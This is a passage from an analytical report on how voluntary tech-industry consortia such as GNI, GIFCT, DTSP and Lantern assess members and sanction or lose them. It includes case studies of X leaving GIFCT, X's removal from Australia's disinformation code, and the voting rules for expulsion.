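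Another change lets assessors consider independently checked compliance with regulations such as the EU's Digital Services Act. This avoids duplicate work and may provide better evidence than GNI could collect. It helps only where the regulation and GNI's standards cover the same issues. Checks on how a platform manages risks in Europe, for example, provide little evidence of how a company handles a shutdown order elsewhere.

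GNI has also spread the assessments out, since reviewing 11 companies at once had overloaded the board. Under the schedule Aung set out, nine companies would have received a final determination by the end of 2025, but only six had completed their assessments by then. Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare followed in 2026, and Anjum reports that GNI will publish the results in 2027. The previous round ended in 2022, so Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson went more than three years between assessments, longer than the interval in GNI's rules.

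The new timetable also left gaps in what the assessors cover. The fourth round examined conduct up to 1 October 2021. The toolkit starts the reporting period for the last group of companies in the fifth round on 1 October 2022, and allows cases from the year in between only by exception. That year includes the first seven months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when some members presumably faced unusually hard decisions.

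### DTSP's maturity scale

DTSP divides its five commitments into 35 best practices, such as publishing periodic transparency reports. Under its assessment method, the Safe Framework, a company rates how well developed each practice is on a five-step scale: ad hoc, repeatable, defined, managed and optimised. A practice is ad hoc if the company carries it out incompletely, informally or inconsistently, and optimised if the company has documented it, manages it and keeps improving it. Larger companies and riskier products need a deeper assessment.

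The maturity scale has no pass mark. A company that rated most of its practices as ad hoc would be making an embarrassing admission, but it would still be carrying out those practices to some extent. Other members could say it had broken a commitment only if it had done practically nothing to meet it. A maturity scale is therefore much less useful for deciding whether to discipline a member than for deciding where to spend next year's budget.

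DTSP published only pooled results from the ten self-assessments of 2022. Pooling probably encouraged candour, because no company's weakest scores would be made public. But companies may interpret a term like "managed" differently, and readers could not correct for this without knowing which company gave which score.

The framework is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, but it is still not enforceable because it only makes recommendations. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and auditors normally certify organisations only against requirements. An outside auditor could still use the standard to describe a company's practices, which would be an improvement on self-assessment. For an auditor to give a pass or fail, someone else would have to make the recommended practices mandatory. An advertiser could do this by writing selected practices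 into its contracts with platforms, and a regulator could do it by referring to the standard in a rule.

### GIFCT's six criteria

GIFCT's membership criteria are easier to check than GNI's or DTSP's, largely because most of them concern public documents. GIFCT explains what each criterion requires in practice.

| Criterion | What a company has to show |
|---|---|
| A ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity | An explicit prohibition in a public policy |
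| Handling of user reports and appeals | An explanation of how users can report content and appeal decisions |
| Interest in new technical solutions | An outline of its automated moderation, or an expression of interest in GIFCT's tools |
| Transparency reports | A regular report that includes general takedown numbers |
| Respect for human rights | A public commitment that refers to the UN's principles on business and human rights and explains how they apply to moderation |
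| Support for civil society | An account of how it seeks to collaborate with civil society groups |

Meeting the standard reveals little about a platform's performance. The transparency criterion requires only general takedown figures, so a platform could apparently satisfy GIFCT with a total that consists mostly of spam. The criterion on reports and appeals calls for the ability to receive, review and act on them, but a company meets it by explaining the procedure to users. GIFCT sets no maximum response time and no target for how much terrorist content a platform should find.

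GIFCT's own staff do most of the checking. Through the Membership Advisory Program, they tell an applicant which criteria it doesn't meet, help draft the missing policies and, once everything is in place, conduct a human rights review. GIFCT, its members and its board then confirm the company as a member. The process has some effect on what companies publish. In 2025, six platforms that worked with the programme made a public commitment to human rights and three produced their first transparency report.

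Because the programme continues after admission, the same staff both advise and examine companies. This makes it easy for a struggling platform to ask for help, but could make it awkward for staff to report that platform to the board. The staff also search public sources for terrorist material on a company's service and alert the company to what they find. These searches come closer to testing whether moderation works than anything in the criteria does, but GIFCT offers them as support and sets no threshold at which a company would fail.

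### Checking the hash database

The hash-sharing database has a more definite standard, because every hash is supposed to fit GIFCT's taxonomy. At first the taxonomy covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list, so a reviewer could check whether the group was listed. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence, and after 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. It also introduced labels based on what the material does. About 92 per cent of hashes now carry such a label, and about three-quarters of those are labelled as glorification of terrorism. The wider taxonomy can include attackers who belong to no listed group, but reviewers are more likely to disagree about what glorifies an attack than about whether a group is on a list.

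No outside body had audited the database by 2024. The main published indication of its quality is feedback from members, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had any by the end of 2025, nearly all of it positive. Those roughly 48,000 hashes are not a random sample, because members comment on whatever they come across, and a reviewer who agrees with a label may be more or less likely to say so than one who disagrees. A much smaller random sample would be more informative. If about 5 per cent of entries were wrong, checking around 460 of them at random would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

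Auditing the database would be hard because nobody can rebuild a video from its hash. An auditor would need the original to tell whether an entry belongs there, and the member that submitted it may have deleted the original when its retention period ended. GIFCT says members may remove hashes when this happens, but they don't have to. Either members would have to keep a random selection of originals for longer, which privacy laws may restrict, or auditors would have to check new entries soon after they arrive. GIFCT added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, so a few hundred checks a year would not be a heavy burden.

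### Process and outcome

All three consortia rely almost entirely on process standards, which require a company to have certain procedures, rather than outcome standards, which require a certain result. For example, GNI requires a telecoms operator to have a way to escalate a shutdown order but sets no limit on how many shutdowns the operator may carry out.

There are good arguments for judging members by their procedures, because results depend heavily on other people. A telecom operator in an authoritarian country may resist government orders skilfully and still carry out more shutdowns than a careless operator in Norway. Takedown figures are just as ambiguous, since a platform that removes twice as many terrorist videos as last year may have improved its detection, or extremists may have uploaded twice as many. Targets can also do harm. A platform that had to remove 99 per cent of attack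 footage within an hour would probably delete news reports and human rights evidence too. Assessors can also examine procedures before anything goes wrong.

A company can meet a process standard with a procedure that achieves nothing. Responsible Care's reviewers, for instance, checked that plans existed but not that they worked. GNI's case studies are a serious attempt to avoid this problem, and neither GIFCT nor DTSP has an equivalent. But GNI's board receives a small, hand-picked set of cases and then has to reduce everything to a yes or a no.

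Outsiders have shown that finer distinctions are possible. In the *Executive Summary* of its latest telecoms review, Ranking Digital Rights scores 12 companies on transparency. The average was 34 out of 100, up from 29 in 2022. Eight companies scored between 36 and 42, and Ooredoo came last with 14. Solis, writing for the same organisation, found that all 12 disclosed something about how they respond to shutdown demands, but only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many they had received.

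These scores measure what companies publish, so a low score doesn't contradict a favourable finding from GNI, whose assessors see material that outside rankers can't. An outside ranking may also stop covering a company for reasons unrelated to its results. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), on large technology companies, dropped Yahoo despite its comparatively good earlier results, because its private-equity ownership put it outside the selection criteria. Still, a score out of 100, unlike GNI's verdict, can show that one company is worse than another, or worse than it was three years ago.

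A consortium can avoid both vague procedures and crude targets by requiring members to report facts about their process that can be counted. GNI could require each operator to report, where the law permits, how many shutdown demands it received, how many came in writing and how many it questioned. An assessor could check these figures against the operator's logs. The operator could still decide how to respond to each demand, but a missing or false figure would be a breach that the board could recognise without judging anyone's good faith. Similarly, if a frontier AI company records the dates on which it tests and releases a model, an assessor can check whether it kept a promise to test before release.

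## Sanctions on paper: votes, deadlines and appeals

A checker's finding of a breach is only evidence, and somebody still has to decide what consequences the member will face. GNI has published a procedure that ends in expulsion, GIFCT has published one for misuse of its shared tools, and DTSP has published none.

### From corrective plan to expulsion at GNI

Suppose an assessor reports that a telecoms operator keeps no record of police demands. Under the Global Network Initiative's accountability framework, the operator writes a corrective action plan and reports its progress at set intervals to GNI's executive director. Staff and other members may help with the plan, and none of these steps requires a vote.

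If the operator does nothing, the board may place it under special review. The board can do the same to a company that is out of compliance for other reasons or no longer meets the conditions for taking part. A special review lasts 120 days, or less if the company achieves compliance sooner, but the board may extend it, with no maximum, for as long as the company needs to fix the problem. The framework doesn't suspend any of the company's rights during the review, so the operator can apparently keep voting and attending meetings, and the immediate consequence is embarrassment in front of its peers.

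Expulsion, which the charter calls termination, requires "appropriate notice and opportunity to remedy". The charter sets no length for either, and it doesn't require a special review first or provide for an appeal. An expelled company can reapply after two years if the board finds that it has corrected the problem.

That last condition probably matters more than the two years. In the earlier example, permanent expulsion deterred a company if the consortium caught cheating about 22 per cent of the time. If the company knows it can return after two years, expulsion costs it only two years of its net gain from membership, at 5 a year, or about 8.6 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The company saved 10 by cheating, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. But if it has to comply throughout its second year outside, paying 10 and getting nothing, the cost rises to about 16.7. The consortium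 then needs to catch cheating 60 per cent of the time to deter it.

### Nine votes out of thirteen

The Global Network Initiative's charter requires votes from two-thirds of the full board, including at least half of each group, to expel a member. With 13 board members, that means at least nine votes in favour.

| Group | Seats | Votes needed | Opponents who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
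| NGOs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent chair | 1 | None | Cannot block alone |
| Full board | 13 | 9 | 5 |

An expulsion can be blocked by any five members, four companies, two NGOs, both academics or the investor alone. The thresholds are based on all seats rather than the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An empty seat can make blocking easier. If one company seat is vacant, the other five companies share its vote and have 1.2 votes each. Three of them can then block an expulsion, because the other two have only 2.4 votes between them, too few to meet the company threshold.

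The company facing expulsion may itself have a seat on the board, in which case it would presumably have to recuse itself. The charter leaves a recused member out of its group's count, so five companies remain. Three of them must agree, so three opponents can block the expulsion. Recusal alone doesn't weaken the accused company's position within the group, because if it could vote, it would still need three allies to make up the four opponents required. Its position is weaker if the companies send an alternate to vote in its place, which the charter allows. The group then has six votes again, and the accused company needs four allies.

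The charter is less clear about how recusal affects the count for the full board. If the recused member still counts toward the total of 13, nine of the other 12 must agree, so any four can block. If the total drops to 12, eight votes are enough and blocking takes five.

GNI requires the same majority to find a company compliant as to place it under special review. Two NGOs therefore can't expel a company, but they can block a favourable finding. This may be their strongest leverage, because GNI has to publish the board's determination for each company it assesses. The charter has no rule for cases where neither compliance nor special review gets nine votes. Extending a review doesn't need the larger majority, so a company's supporters may be able to extend its review more easily than its critics can expel it.

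### What GNI can keep confidential

The charter forbids staff, board members, participants and assessors from disclosing anything a participant has identified as confidential, or even "the existence or subject matter" of confidential discussions. The board's published meeting summaries cover only non-confidential discussions, without attribution.

GNI could therefore place a company under special review, watch it fix the problem and close the matter without any outsider finding out. The lack of public reports doesn't prove that GNI has never used the procedure. GNI may publish whether a member is in good standing, but the charter doesn't specify whether a company under special review still is. An expulsion would be harder to hide because the company would disappear from the list of members, though readers might assume it had resigned.

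Secrecy probably makes companies more willing to admit problems, and it gives a company that made an honest mistake time to recover. But a secret penalty deters only those who hear about it.

### GIFCT's five steps

In its *Tech Solutions Code of Conduct*, GIFCT (2022) comes closer than GNI to the graduated sanctions that Ostrom described.

| Step | Type of violation | Consequence | Who learns of it |
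|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Accidental, or unexpected use that could lead to a violation | Private written notice | The board |
| Warning | One incident or a series | Warning from the executive director, including what will follow if the conduct continues | The board, and the public through an anonymous summary |
| Temporary ban | Serious, including sustained misuse | Loss of specific tools for a set period | The board and the advisory committee, and the public through an anonymous summary |
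| Permanent ban, expulsion or both | Extreme, or part of a pattern | Permanent loss of specific tools and possibly of membership | The public, with a detailed explanation |
| Legal action | Breach of a legal agreement that harms GIFCT or other members | A claim for damages or another remedy | The public, with a detailed explanation |

The severity of the violation determines which step applies, so sanctions don't have to start at the lowest one. If an engineer accidentally uploaded the wrong batch of hashes, the company would probably get a private notice. A company that sold hashes to an outsider could face an immediate permanent ban.

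Because GIFCT controls access to the database, it can temporarily take something valuable from a company while keeping it in the consortium. GNI has no equivalent sanction.

Outsiders can't judge whether a member has broken the code, because GIFCT removed the examples of acceptable and unacceptable use from the published version for security reasons. GIFCT's leadership decides on the penalty after consulting the member, and also consults the board. The member then has 10 business days to appeal in writing and must point out where GIFCT departed from its own guidelines. The board has 30 business days to uphold, change or reverse the decision, and its ruling is final.

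The appeal therefore goes to the same board that GIFCT's leadership consulted about the penalty. The published code has no recusal rule, so YouTube and Twitch, which both sit on the board in 2026, could be involved twice in a small video platform's case.

The board may ask the Independent Advisory Committee for its opinion on an appeal. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), the committee's chair also sits on the board without a vote, so at least one outsider can join the discussion. But GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor, and the looser advisory arrangement it announced in November may change the role.

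### Members that stop meeting the standard

The code covers only GIFCT's tools, so a platform that dropped its ban on terrorist content would not violate the code. GIFCT's *Membership* page sets no deadline or penalty for a member that stops meeting the entry criteria.

GIFCT may have such a rule elsewhere. According to its 2024 annual report, its board revised the bylaws that year and adopted a consolidated set of membership and governance policies. These presumably allow the board to remove a member, since compulsory dues would otherwise be hard to enforce. But GIFCT's membership and governance pages don't reproduce these documents, so readers can't tell from them who would decide, by what vote, or how long a member would have to recover.

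The membership and hash-sharing chapters of the 2024 report cover new members, labels and deleted hashes, but record no warning, ban or expulsion. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), a summary of the next report, doesn't mention any either. Under the code, GIFCT promises an anonymous summary of every warning, so the absence of warnings from these documents is better evidence than GNI's silence that no member was warned for misusing the tools. It isn't evidence about private corrections, which GIFCT doesn't have to publish, or about how GIFCT treats members that no longer meet the criteria.

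DTSP has published no penalties, and its best practices and assessment framework make no provision for warnings, suspension or expulsion. Its internal agreements may include such powers, but unpublished penalties do little to reassure the public. A World Economic Forum article (2022) accepted that people "would be right to be sceptical of a company-only process" and said that DTSP was working towards external assessors. Assessors would provide better evidence, but DTSP would still need a rule for what happens after a bad result.

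### The Voluntary Principles and Lantern

The Voluntary Principles Initiative brings together governments, NGOs and companies, mainly in oil, gas and mining, to prevent human rights abuses by the guards and soldiers who protect company sites. Its board approved the current procedure in December 2024.

Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process*, an allegation can start a case at any time if the board finds it credible and significant. The board first talks to the people involved. If it wants to go further, it asks whether the alleged conduct, if confirmed, would meet any of five thresholds for termination:

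- serious or sustained failure to implement the principles in good faith
- sustained neglect of duties such as paying fees and submitting reports
- deliberately giving the initiative false information
- sustained refusal to discuss non-compliance
- conduct likely to bring the initiative into disrepute

A minor breach leads to a corrective plan with a deadline. For a more serious one, the board investigates further and may recommend termination to the plenary, the meeting of all members. The plenary takes the final vote and can still give the member a chance to correct the breach.

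GNI's charter doesn't list false information as a ground for expulsion. It probably should, because GNI's assessors depend so heavily on what companies choose to show them. One weakness of the Voluntary Principles procedure is that a member that misses the deadline in its plan starts over as a new case. The board can move faster the second time, but nothing limits the number of rounds. The Voluntary Principles' confidentiality rules are also stricter than GNI's, and they still apply after a member leaves.

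Since January 2026, the initiative's company and NGO members have had to offer a complaints process to people whose rights they may affect. Under its charter, GNI is to set up a complaints procedure at some point and, until then, forward complaints about a company to that company.

Lantern is closer to GIFCT's database. Lantern belongs to the Tech Coalition, a body of 60 technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse, and participants use it to share signals such as the account details of suspected offenders. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's human rights risks, every participant signs a single agreement. If a company violates the agreement, the Tech Coalition notifies the company, works with it to correct the violation, and can remove it from the programme.

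Participants must also complete training and a compliance review every year. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* states that 30 of 31 did so and remained in good standing, while the other had joined too late in December to be eligible. Only 23 met the separate engagement standard, which requires recurring contributions of signals, feedback or results, so at least seven companies stayed in good standing without meeting it. The Tech Coalition explains that companies need time to prepare, and its compliance update mentions no removals.

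But the report names eight companies that are not yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. Publishing the list puts some pressure on those companies without any member having to vote against another, though the Tech Coalition doesn't present the list as a penalty.

The Tech Coalition has published no penalty for breaking its wider safety standard. Its *Membership criteria* apply to current members as well as applicants, but include no procedure for a member that stops meeting them. Progress beyond the criteria is voluntary. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* shows that 54 of the 57 members that answered a survey had made at least one of the tracked improvements. Like GIFCT, the Tech Coalition has clearer rules for companies that misuse a shared tool than for companies that neglect safety.

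### Choices for a designer

Member companies know the work best, but as judges they may want to protect a partner or hurt a rival. GNI's mixed board reduces both dangers, but it also gives each group a veto. Different people should hear appeals. A small panel with no company employees would be enough, and it might also reduce the antitrust risk of letting competitors expel one another.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, lets a majority of its directors expel a member for any reason. To see how much the voting rule matters, suppose each of 13 board members independently has a 50 per cent chance of favouring expulsion when the case divides the board and an 80 per cent chance when the case is strong.

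| Rule | Chance of expulsion, divided board | Chance of expulsion, strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (7 of 13) | 50% | 99% |
| Two-thirds (9 of 13) | 13% | 90% |
| Two-thirds and half of each group | 7% | 66% |

The two-thirds rule provides most of the protection against a hasty expulsion. Adding GNI's group rule lowers the risk only slightly more, but lets a company survive a strong case for expulsion about a third of the time, largely because one investor can block the vote. Real board members influence one another, so the true figures will differ. The group rule also stops one part of the membership from imposing its will on another, a purpose the model doesn't account for. A designer who wants that protection could give every group at least three seats, or put the investor and the academics in one group.

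**How long to fix a breach.** Deadlines work best for breaches that anyone can verify. Under the Linux Foundation's *Good Standing Policy* (2017), a member that hasn't paid its fees receives a notice 60 days after the due date and loses its good standing after 75. A consortium could treat a missing safety report the same way, without anyone having to accuse a colleague of bad faith. A company may need longer to rewrite its procedures, but the consortium could cap the number of extensions or require the larger majority to grant one.

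Some breaches can't be undone. A telecoms operator can't take back a dissident's messages once the police have them, and an AI company can't recall a model after others have downloaded it. A consortium needs to penalize the original act in such cases, because giving members a chance to remedy the breach would let each of them commit it once without penalty.

GIFCT's code has the most sensible rule on what to publish, which is to disclose more as the violation becomes more serious. GNI could adopt a modest version by publishing how many special reviews it opened and closed each year, without names. This would work less well for frontier AI, because if a consortium had only five members, journalists could probably work out which one had been warned.

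## What happened when members broke the standard or left

Since Elon Musk bought X, formerly Twitter, in October 2022, the company has chosen to leave two voluntary schemes, GIFCT and the European Union's code on disinformation. An independent panel also removed it from a similar voluntary code in Australia. Only the Australian case involved a formal finding that X was in breach.

### How X left GIFCT

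From the day before the takeover to the end of May 2023, X cut its trust and safety workforce by 30 per cent, from 4,062 employees and contractors to 2,849. The Independent reported these figures after Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commission, published X's answers to its questions. Software can do some of the work, so a smaller team doesn't prove that X neglected terrorist content. But a company could make a cut this large and still meet all six of GIFCT's criteria.

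GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023) warned of "significant reductions in online trust and safety capabilities" at certain platforms. The committee also wrote that some members were not meeting the basic commitment to address terrorist and violent extremist content, and that it couldn't tell how GIFCT was monitoring the changes. The committee named no company, but The Sunday Times identified X as the target of the warning about cuts, according to Reuters' *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*.

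The committee asked GIFCT to assess how much moderation capacity each member had, and to hold the companies on its board to the same principles as everyone else. GIFCT (2024) replied that it "is not a scrutiny body for members". It welcomed a suggestion for improving its own transparency reports, but didn't address the statement that some members were falling short. Representatives of Meta and Microsoft signed the reply as successive chairs of the board.

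One reasonable argument for keeping the advisers away from individual companies is that several advisers represent governments, and a platform may not want an interior ministry examining how it moderates political speech. But if the advisers can't scrutinise members, the job falls to GIFCT's staff and to a board of members' competitors, which at the time included X.

In 2024 Reuters, again citing The Sunday Times, reported that GIFCT members thought X's seat on the board undermined the group's credibility, and that X was no longer making its full financial contribution. Researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism and extremism, had found propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad on X in less than ten minutes. The search shows that the material was easy to find, but not how much of it there was or whether X was worse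 than before the takeover.

The other founders had several reasons to avoid a confrontation with X. One was money. GIFCT's top tier of contributions in 2024 was more than $750,000 a company, so a founder paying at that level would supply nearly a quarter of the $3.2 million that members gave in total. Another was their own conduct. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) points out that several of the founders had cut trust and safety staff and changed their policies, so expelling X for cutting too deeply would have set a precedent that could apply to them. They also faced a legal risk, since X sued a group of advertisers in August 2024 over an alleged boycott.

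In the summer of 2024, GIFCT's board revised the bylaws so that it could grow to between five and seven companies, including at least one small platform. However, the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) records that the board had fallen to three companies after "X's stepping out", which Stabile dates to late 2024.

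X remained a member for some time after it left the board. In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory, and X ended its membership the same year. GIFCT says the dues are meant to make its finances more sustainable and equitable, and doesn't link them to X. Still, the change would have affected X, because a company that stopped contributing had previously broken no rule and now had to pay or leave. A company's membership could therefore end without anyone on the board accusing it of tolerating terrorist propaganda.

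GIFCT said little about the departure. Its review of the year, GIFCT's *2025* (2025), listed six companies that had joined and didn't mention X. The later annual report covered the exit in two sentences, in which GIFCT said X had left because it wanted to focus on internal work, thanked X, and looked forward to working with it at events. Neither sentence mentioned the unpaid contributions or the advisers' concerns. Someone who read only the annual report would think X had left in good standing, which may formally be true.

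When X left, it lost access to the hash-sharing database, the incident response system and the members' portal. Like the other founders, X could probably manage without these more easily than a small platform could. X can still attend GIFCT's public events, and GIFCT's working groups are open to non-member companies.

The effect on GIFCT is harder to estimate. Stabile warns that the database will become less useful if large platforms contribute fewer hashes, but also notes that only YouTube publishes how many it contributes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the database lost when X left. GIFCT's income was about 17 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024, although the 2025 figure includes contributions from outside the membership.

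### TikTok's long wait

TikTok was trying to join GIFCT while X was leaving. *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member* (Southey, 2022) reports that TikTok had already gone through a mentorship programme run by Tech Against Terrorism, which then prepared applicants for GIFCT. GIFCT admitted TikTok only in 2025, about three years later. In the meantime, TikTok took part in GIFCT's working groups, and both TikTok and X were on the list of participants in 2024.

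Neither TikTok nor the consortium has given a public reason for the delay. TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025) describes the company's admission as recognition of years of consistent effort. TikTok may have applied late or needed time to meet the criteria, or the board may have had doubts about it. The advisory committee couldn't have explained the delay to outsiders, because in 2023 it complained that the board left it out of some membership decisions, and it asked for the reasoning behind them.

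Still, the contrast with X shows that GIFCT has more leverage over applicants than over members. An applicant receives nothing until it satisfies GIFCT, so the board can wait. To discipline a member, the board has to act against a company that already has the benefits and may have a vote. A consortium could regain some of that leverage by having membership lapse every two or three years unless the company shows that it still meets the criteria. The board would then have to vote to keep a failing member instead of voting to remove it.

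TikTok's announcement also includes the kind of figures GIFCT could ask everyone to provide. In the first half of 2025, the company removed more than 6.5 million videos for breaking its rules on violent and hateful organisations. It found 98.9 per cent of them before anyone reported them, and removed 94 per cent within 24 hours. These percentages leave out the videos TikTok missed, so they are less impressive than they look. But a company that published them every six months would find it hard to hide a collapse in its moderation.

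### Australia removes X from a code

The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation is a voluntary agreement among technology companies. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an industry association, administers it. Each company that signs the code writes its own misinformation policies and, under provision 5.11, must give users a way to report content that violates those policies.

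X had a policy against certain misleading claims during referendum campaigns. In October 2023 Australians were due to vote on whether to create an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament. Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status* gives the campaign group's account of what happened:

- 26 September: Reset Tech Australia noticed that X's tool for reporting political misinformation had apparently disappeared.
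- 27 September: it tried to contact X and got no response.
- 3 October: it took the matter to DIGI.
- 14 October: Australia voted.
- 27 November: DIGI announced that X was no longer a signatory.

DIGI had a subcommittee judge the complaint. According to UTS (2023), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, the subcommittee's members were independent of both DIGI and the companies that had signed the code. X agreed to send representatives to a hearing, then withdrew them with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health. Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach* reported that the company made no written submission and answered none of the subcommittee's questions. The subcommittee called this "disappointing and irresponsible".

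Under its terms of reference, the subcommittee could withdraw a company's signatory status if the breach was serious and the company refused to fix it or to cooperate. As an example of a serious breach, the terms described a company that fails, for an extended period and without a reasonable excuse, to let the public report violations of its policies. In its decision, reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices, the subcommittee said this example summed up what X had done.

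Two features of the code made this decision possible. Anyone could check whether X met the standard, because it either had a reporting tool or it didn't. The subcommittee didn't have to decide whether any post was false, how many moderators X needed or whether it was acting in good faith. The judges also had no reason to fear setting a precedent, since none of them worked for a company that might be judged next. GIFCT had neither advantage when its advisers raised concerns that same year about members' moderation.

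But the penalty was weak. Removal was the strongest action DIGI could take, and *Musk shtick* (Brookes) noted that it released X from the code's reporting commitments. X's reporting had already fallen short. *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data* (How, 2023) found that Twitter was the only company under the code that didn't publish how much Australian content it had removed in 2022. UTS compared the punishment to expelling a student for truancy. In the earlier example, if complying costs a company 10 a year and membership is worth 2 to it, expulsion leaves it 8 better off.

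The decision also came more than six weeks after the vote. The subcommittee took 55 days to deal with the complaint, which is fairly quick for a regulator, but no penalty could undo the fact that users had lacked the reporting tool during the campaign. When a harm is tied to a date, a consortium needs the power to order a temporary fix before it decides the case.

Reset Tech Australia and UTS both argued that the case showed the need for legislation. The Australian government had proposed a bill to let the media regulator fine companies that broke misinformation rules, but critics feared it would restrict free speech. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024, so the code remained voluntary. When the code came up for review in 2025, UTS (2025) was still asking companies for more meaningful data, and pointed to a gap between users' reports about individual posts and complaints about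 a company's systems.

### Why Meta kept its place

A second complaint to the same subcommittee, from Reset Tech Australia, ended differently. It argued that Meta had made misleading claims in a transparency report about how it labelled posts that fact-checkers had found false. The group's *Statement on our complaint against Meta* maintains that technical evidence showed the labels didn't work as Meta claimed, and that Meta refused to correct the record publicly.

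Meta did engage with the process. It offered to add information to its next report, and in April 2024 the subcommittee dismissed the complaint, calling Meta's proposal a "fair and reasonable offer", according to Information Age's *Time for government to regulate big tech*. Reset Tech Australia disputed that description because it had asked for a public correction, not extra wording in a later report.

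The complaint also had to meet a strict test. InnovationAus reported that the subcommittee could find a breach only if information in a transparency report was "materially false". A company can mislead readers without saying anything materially false, for example by describing a labelling system accurately but not mentioning how often it fails.

The two cases concerned different provisions, so they don't show that the subcommittee would have kept X if it had turned up. But cooperation was part of the formal test for removal, and a promise to restore the reporting tool would probably have been enough for X to stay. The terminations Nash describes at the American chemical distributors' association were also for refusing a review. Voluntary bodies seem to find it much easier to punish a company that ignores them than one that attends the hearing and offers a modest correction, and a company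 that breaks the rules deliberately could exploit this.

### Leaving a code in Europe

Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. Signatories made commitments on matters such as political advertising, fake accounts and researchers' access to data. Leaving freed Twitter from those commitments but not from the Digital Services Act, which imposed legal duties on the largest platforms from late August 2023.

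The law imposes many of the same duties as the disinformation code. A very large platform must assess the risks its service creates for elections and public debate, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also keep a public archive of its advertisements. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2025 the code became a recognised code of conduct under the Act. Joining is still voluntary, but if a company refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may take that into account when it decides whether the company has broken the law.

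The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine was for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, and for shortcomings in its advertising archive and in the access it gave researchers. X was not fined for leaving the code, but two of the three breaches concerned the kind of transparency that had been voluntary under the code.

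In 2023, Reset Tech Australia pointed out that X ignored the Australian process while taking part in the Digital Services Act's transparency requirements. Reset Tech concluded that X engages with regulators in proportion to the penalties they can impose. It had an interest in this conclusion, since it was the complainant and wanted stronger legislation. The comparison is still useful because it covers one company under one owner in the same months, which rules out many other explanations.

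A law does not always secure compliance. Brookes reported that X had yet to pay a fine for breaching Australia's online safety rules when DIGI removed the company. The European case took about two years to produce a fine, whereas the Australian subcommittee needed less than two months to act. But the eSafety Commission did obtain the staffing figures, while GIFCT's own advisers had been unable to establish how GIFCT was tracking such staffing cuts.

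### The critics who left GNI

The best-known resignations from GNI came from critics rather than companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, had belonged to GNI since its early days. It resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies.

EFF objected that US law could force companies to cooperate with surveillance and forbid them to discuss it, and that it therefore couldn't know what compromises its fellow members were making. It doubted that even an independent audit would uncover them. It didn't accuse any company of breaking GNI's principles. GNI was then completing its first round of assessments, so EFF had in effect rejected them as evidence before the board announced the results.

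New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights resigned from GNI in 2016, complaining that it relied too heavily on company money and lacked clear standards for measuring companies' performance. The second complaint still applies ten years later, because GNI still makes a finding of good faith instead of rating companies.

A critic's resignation can embarrass a consortium, but the companies keep all their benefits. The critic loses its access to confidential reviews and its influence over decisions, including any part in the NGOs' power to block a favourable finding. That power threatens a company much more directly than a resignation does. If the most sceptical members leave, those who stay may also be easier to satisfy. But an organisation that thinks the evidence is worthless may not want to lend its name to any finding.

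### Meta leaves a renewable energy pledge

A company may also leave because the standard has become more expensive to meet. Meta left RE100, a pledge by companies to use only renewable electricity, in July 2026, while it was building gas-fired power for AI data centres.

Competition in AI raises the cost of such a pledge in two ways. A larger data centre needs more electricity, and a company that waits for new wind farms or grid connections may fall behind a rival that installs gas turbines. In the earlier example, membership was worth 15 a year and compliance cost 10. If the cost rises to 20, the company should leave even though membership is still worth 15. The timing of Meta's exit fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Meta may have had other reasons for dropping the pledge.

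X had changed its mind about how much moderation it wanted, whereas a company under competitive pressure may still agree with the standard. Better detection wouldn't help in either case. A consortium could let members ask for a temporary exemption, with a published reason and an end date, so that a company facing a sudden rise in costs has an alternative to leaving. However, every member might ask for one at the same time.

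### The cases compared

| Case | Breach or dispute | Formal power | What happened | Who moved first | Cost to the one leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at GIFCT | Reported cuts in moderation and missing contributions | No published procedure for members that stop meeting the criteria | X left the board, then GIFCT | X | Shared database, incident response and board seat |
| X in Australia | No tool for reporting referendum misinformation | Removal from the code | Independent subcommittee removed X | Reset Tech Australia, by complaining | Bad publicity, but no more reporting duties |
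| Meta in Australia | Disputed claims in a transparency report | Removal from the code | Subcommittee dismissed the complaint | Reset Tech Australia, by complaining | None, as Meta stayed |
| Twitter and the EU code | Withdrawal from its commitments | None under the code once Twitter had left; fines under EU law | Twitter left, and the law still applied | Twitter | Continued legal duties and scrutiny |
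| EFF and the NYU centre at GNI | Doubts about secrecy, funding and standards | None needed | Both resigned | The critics | Access and influence |
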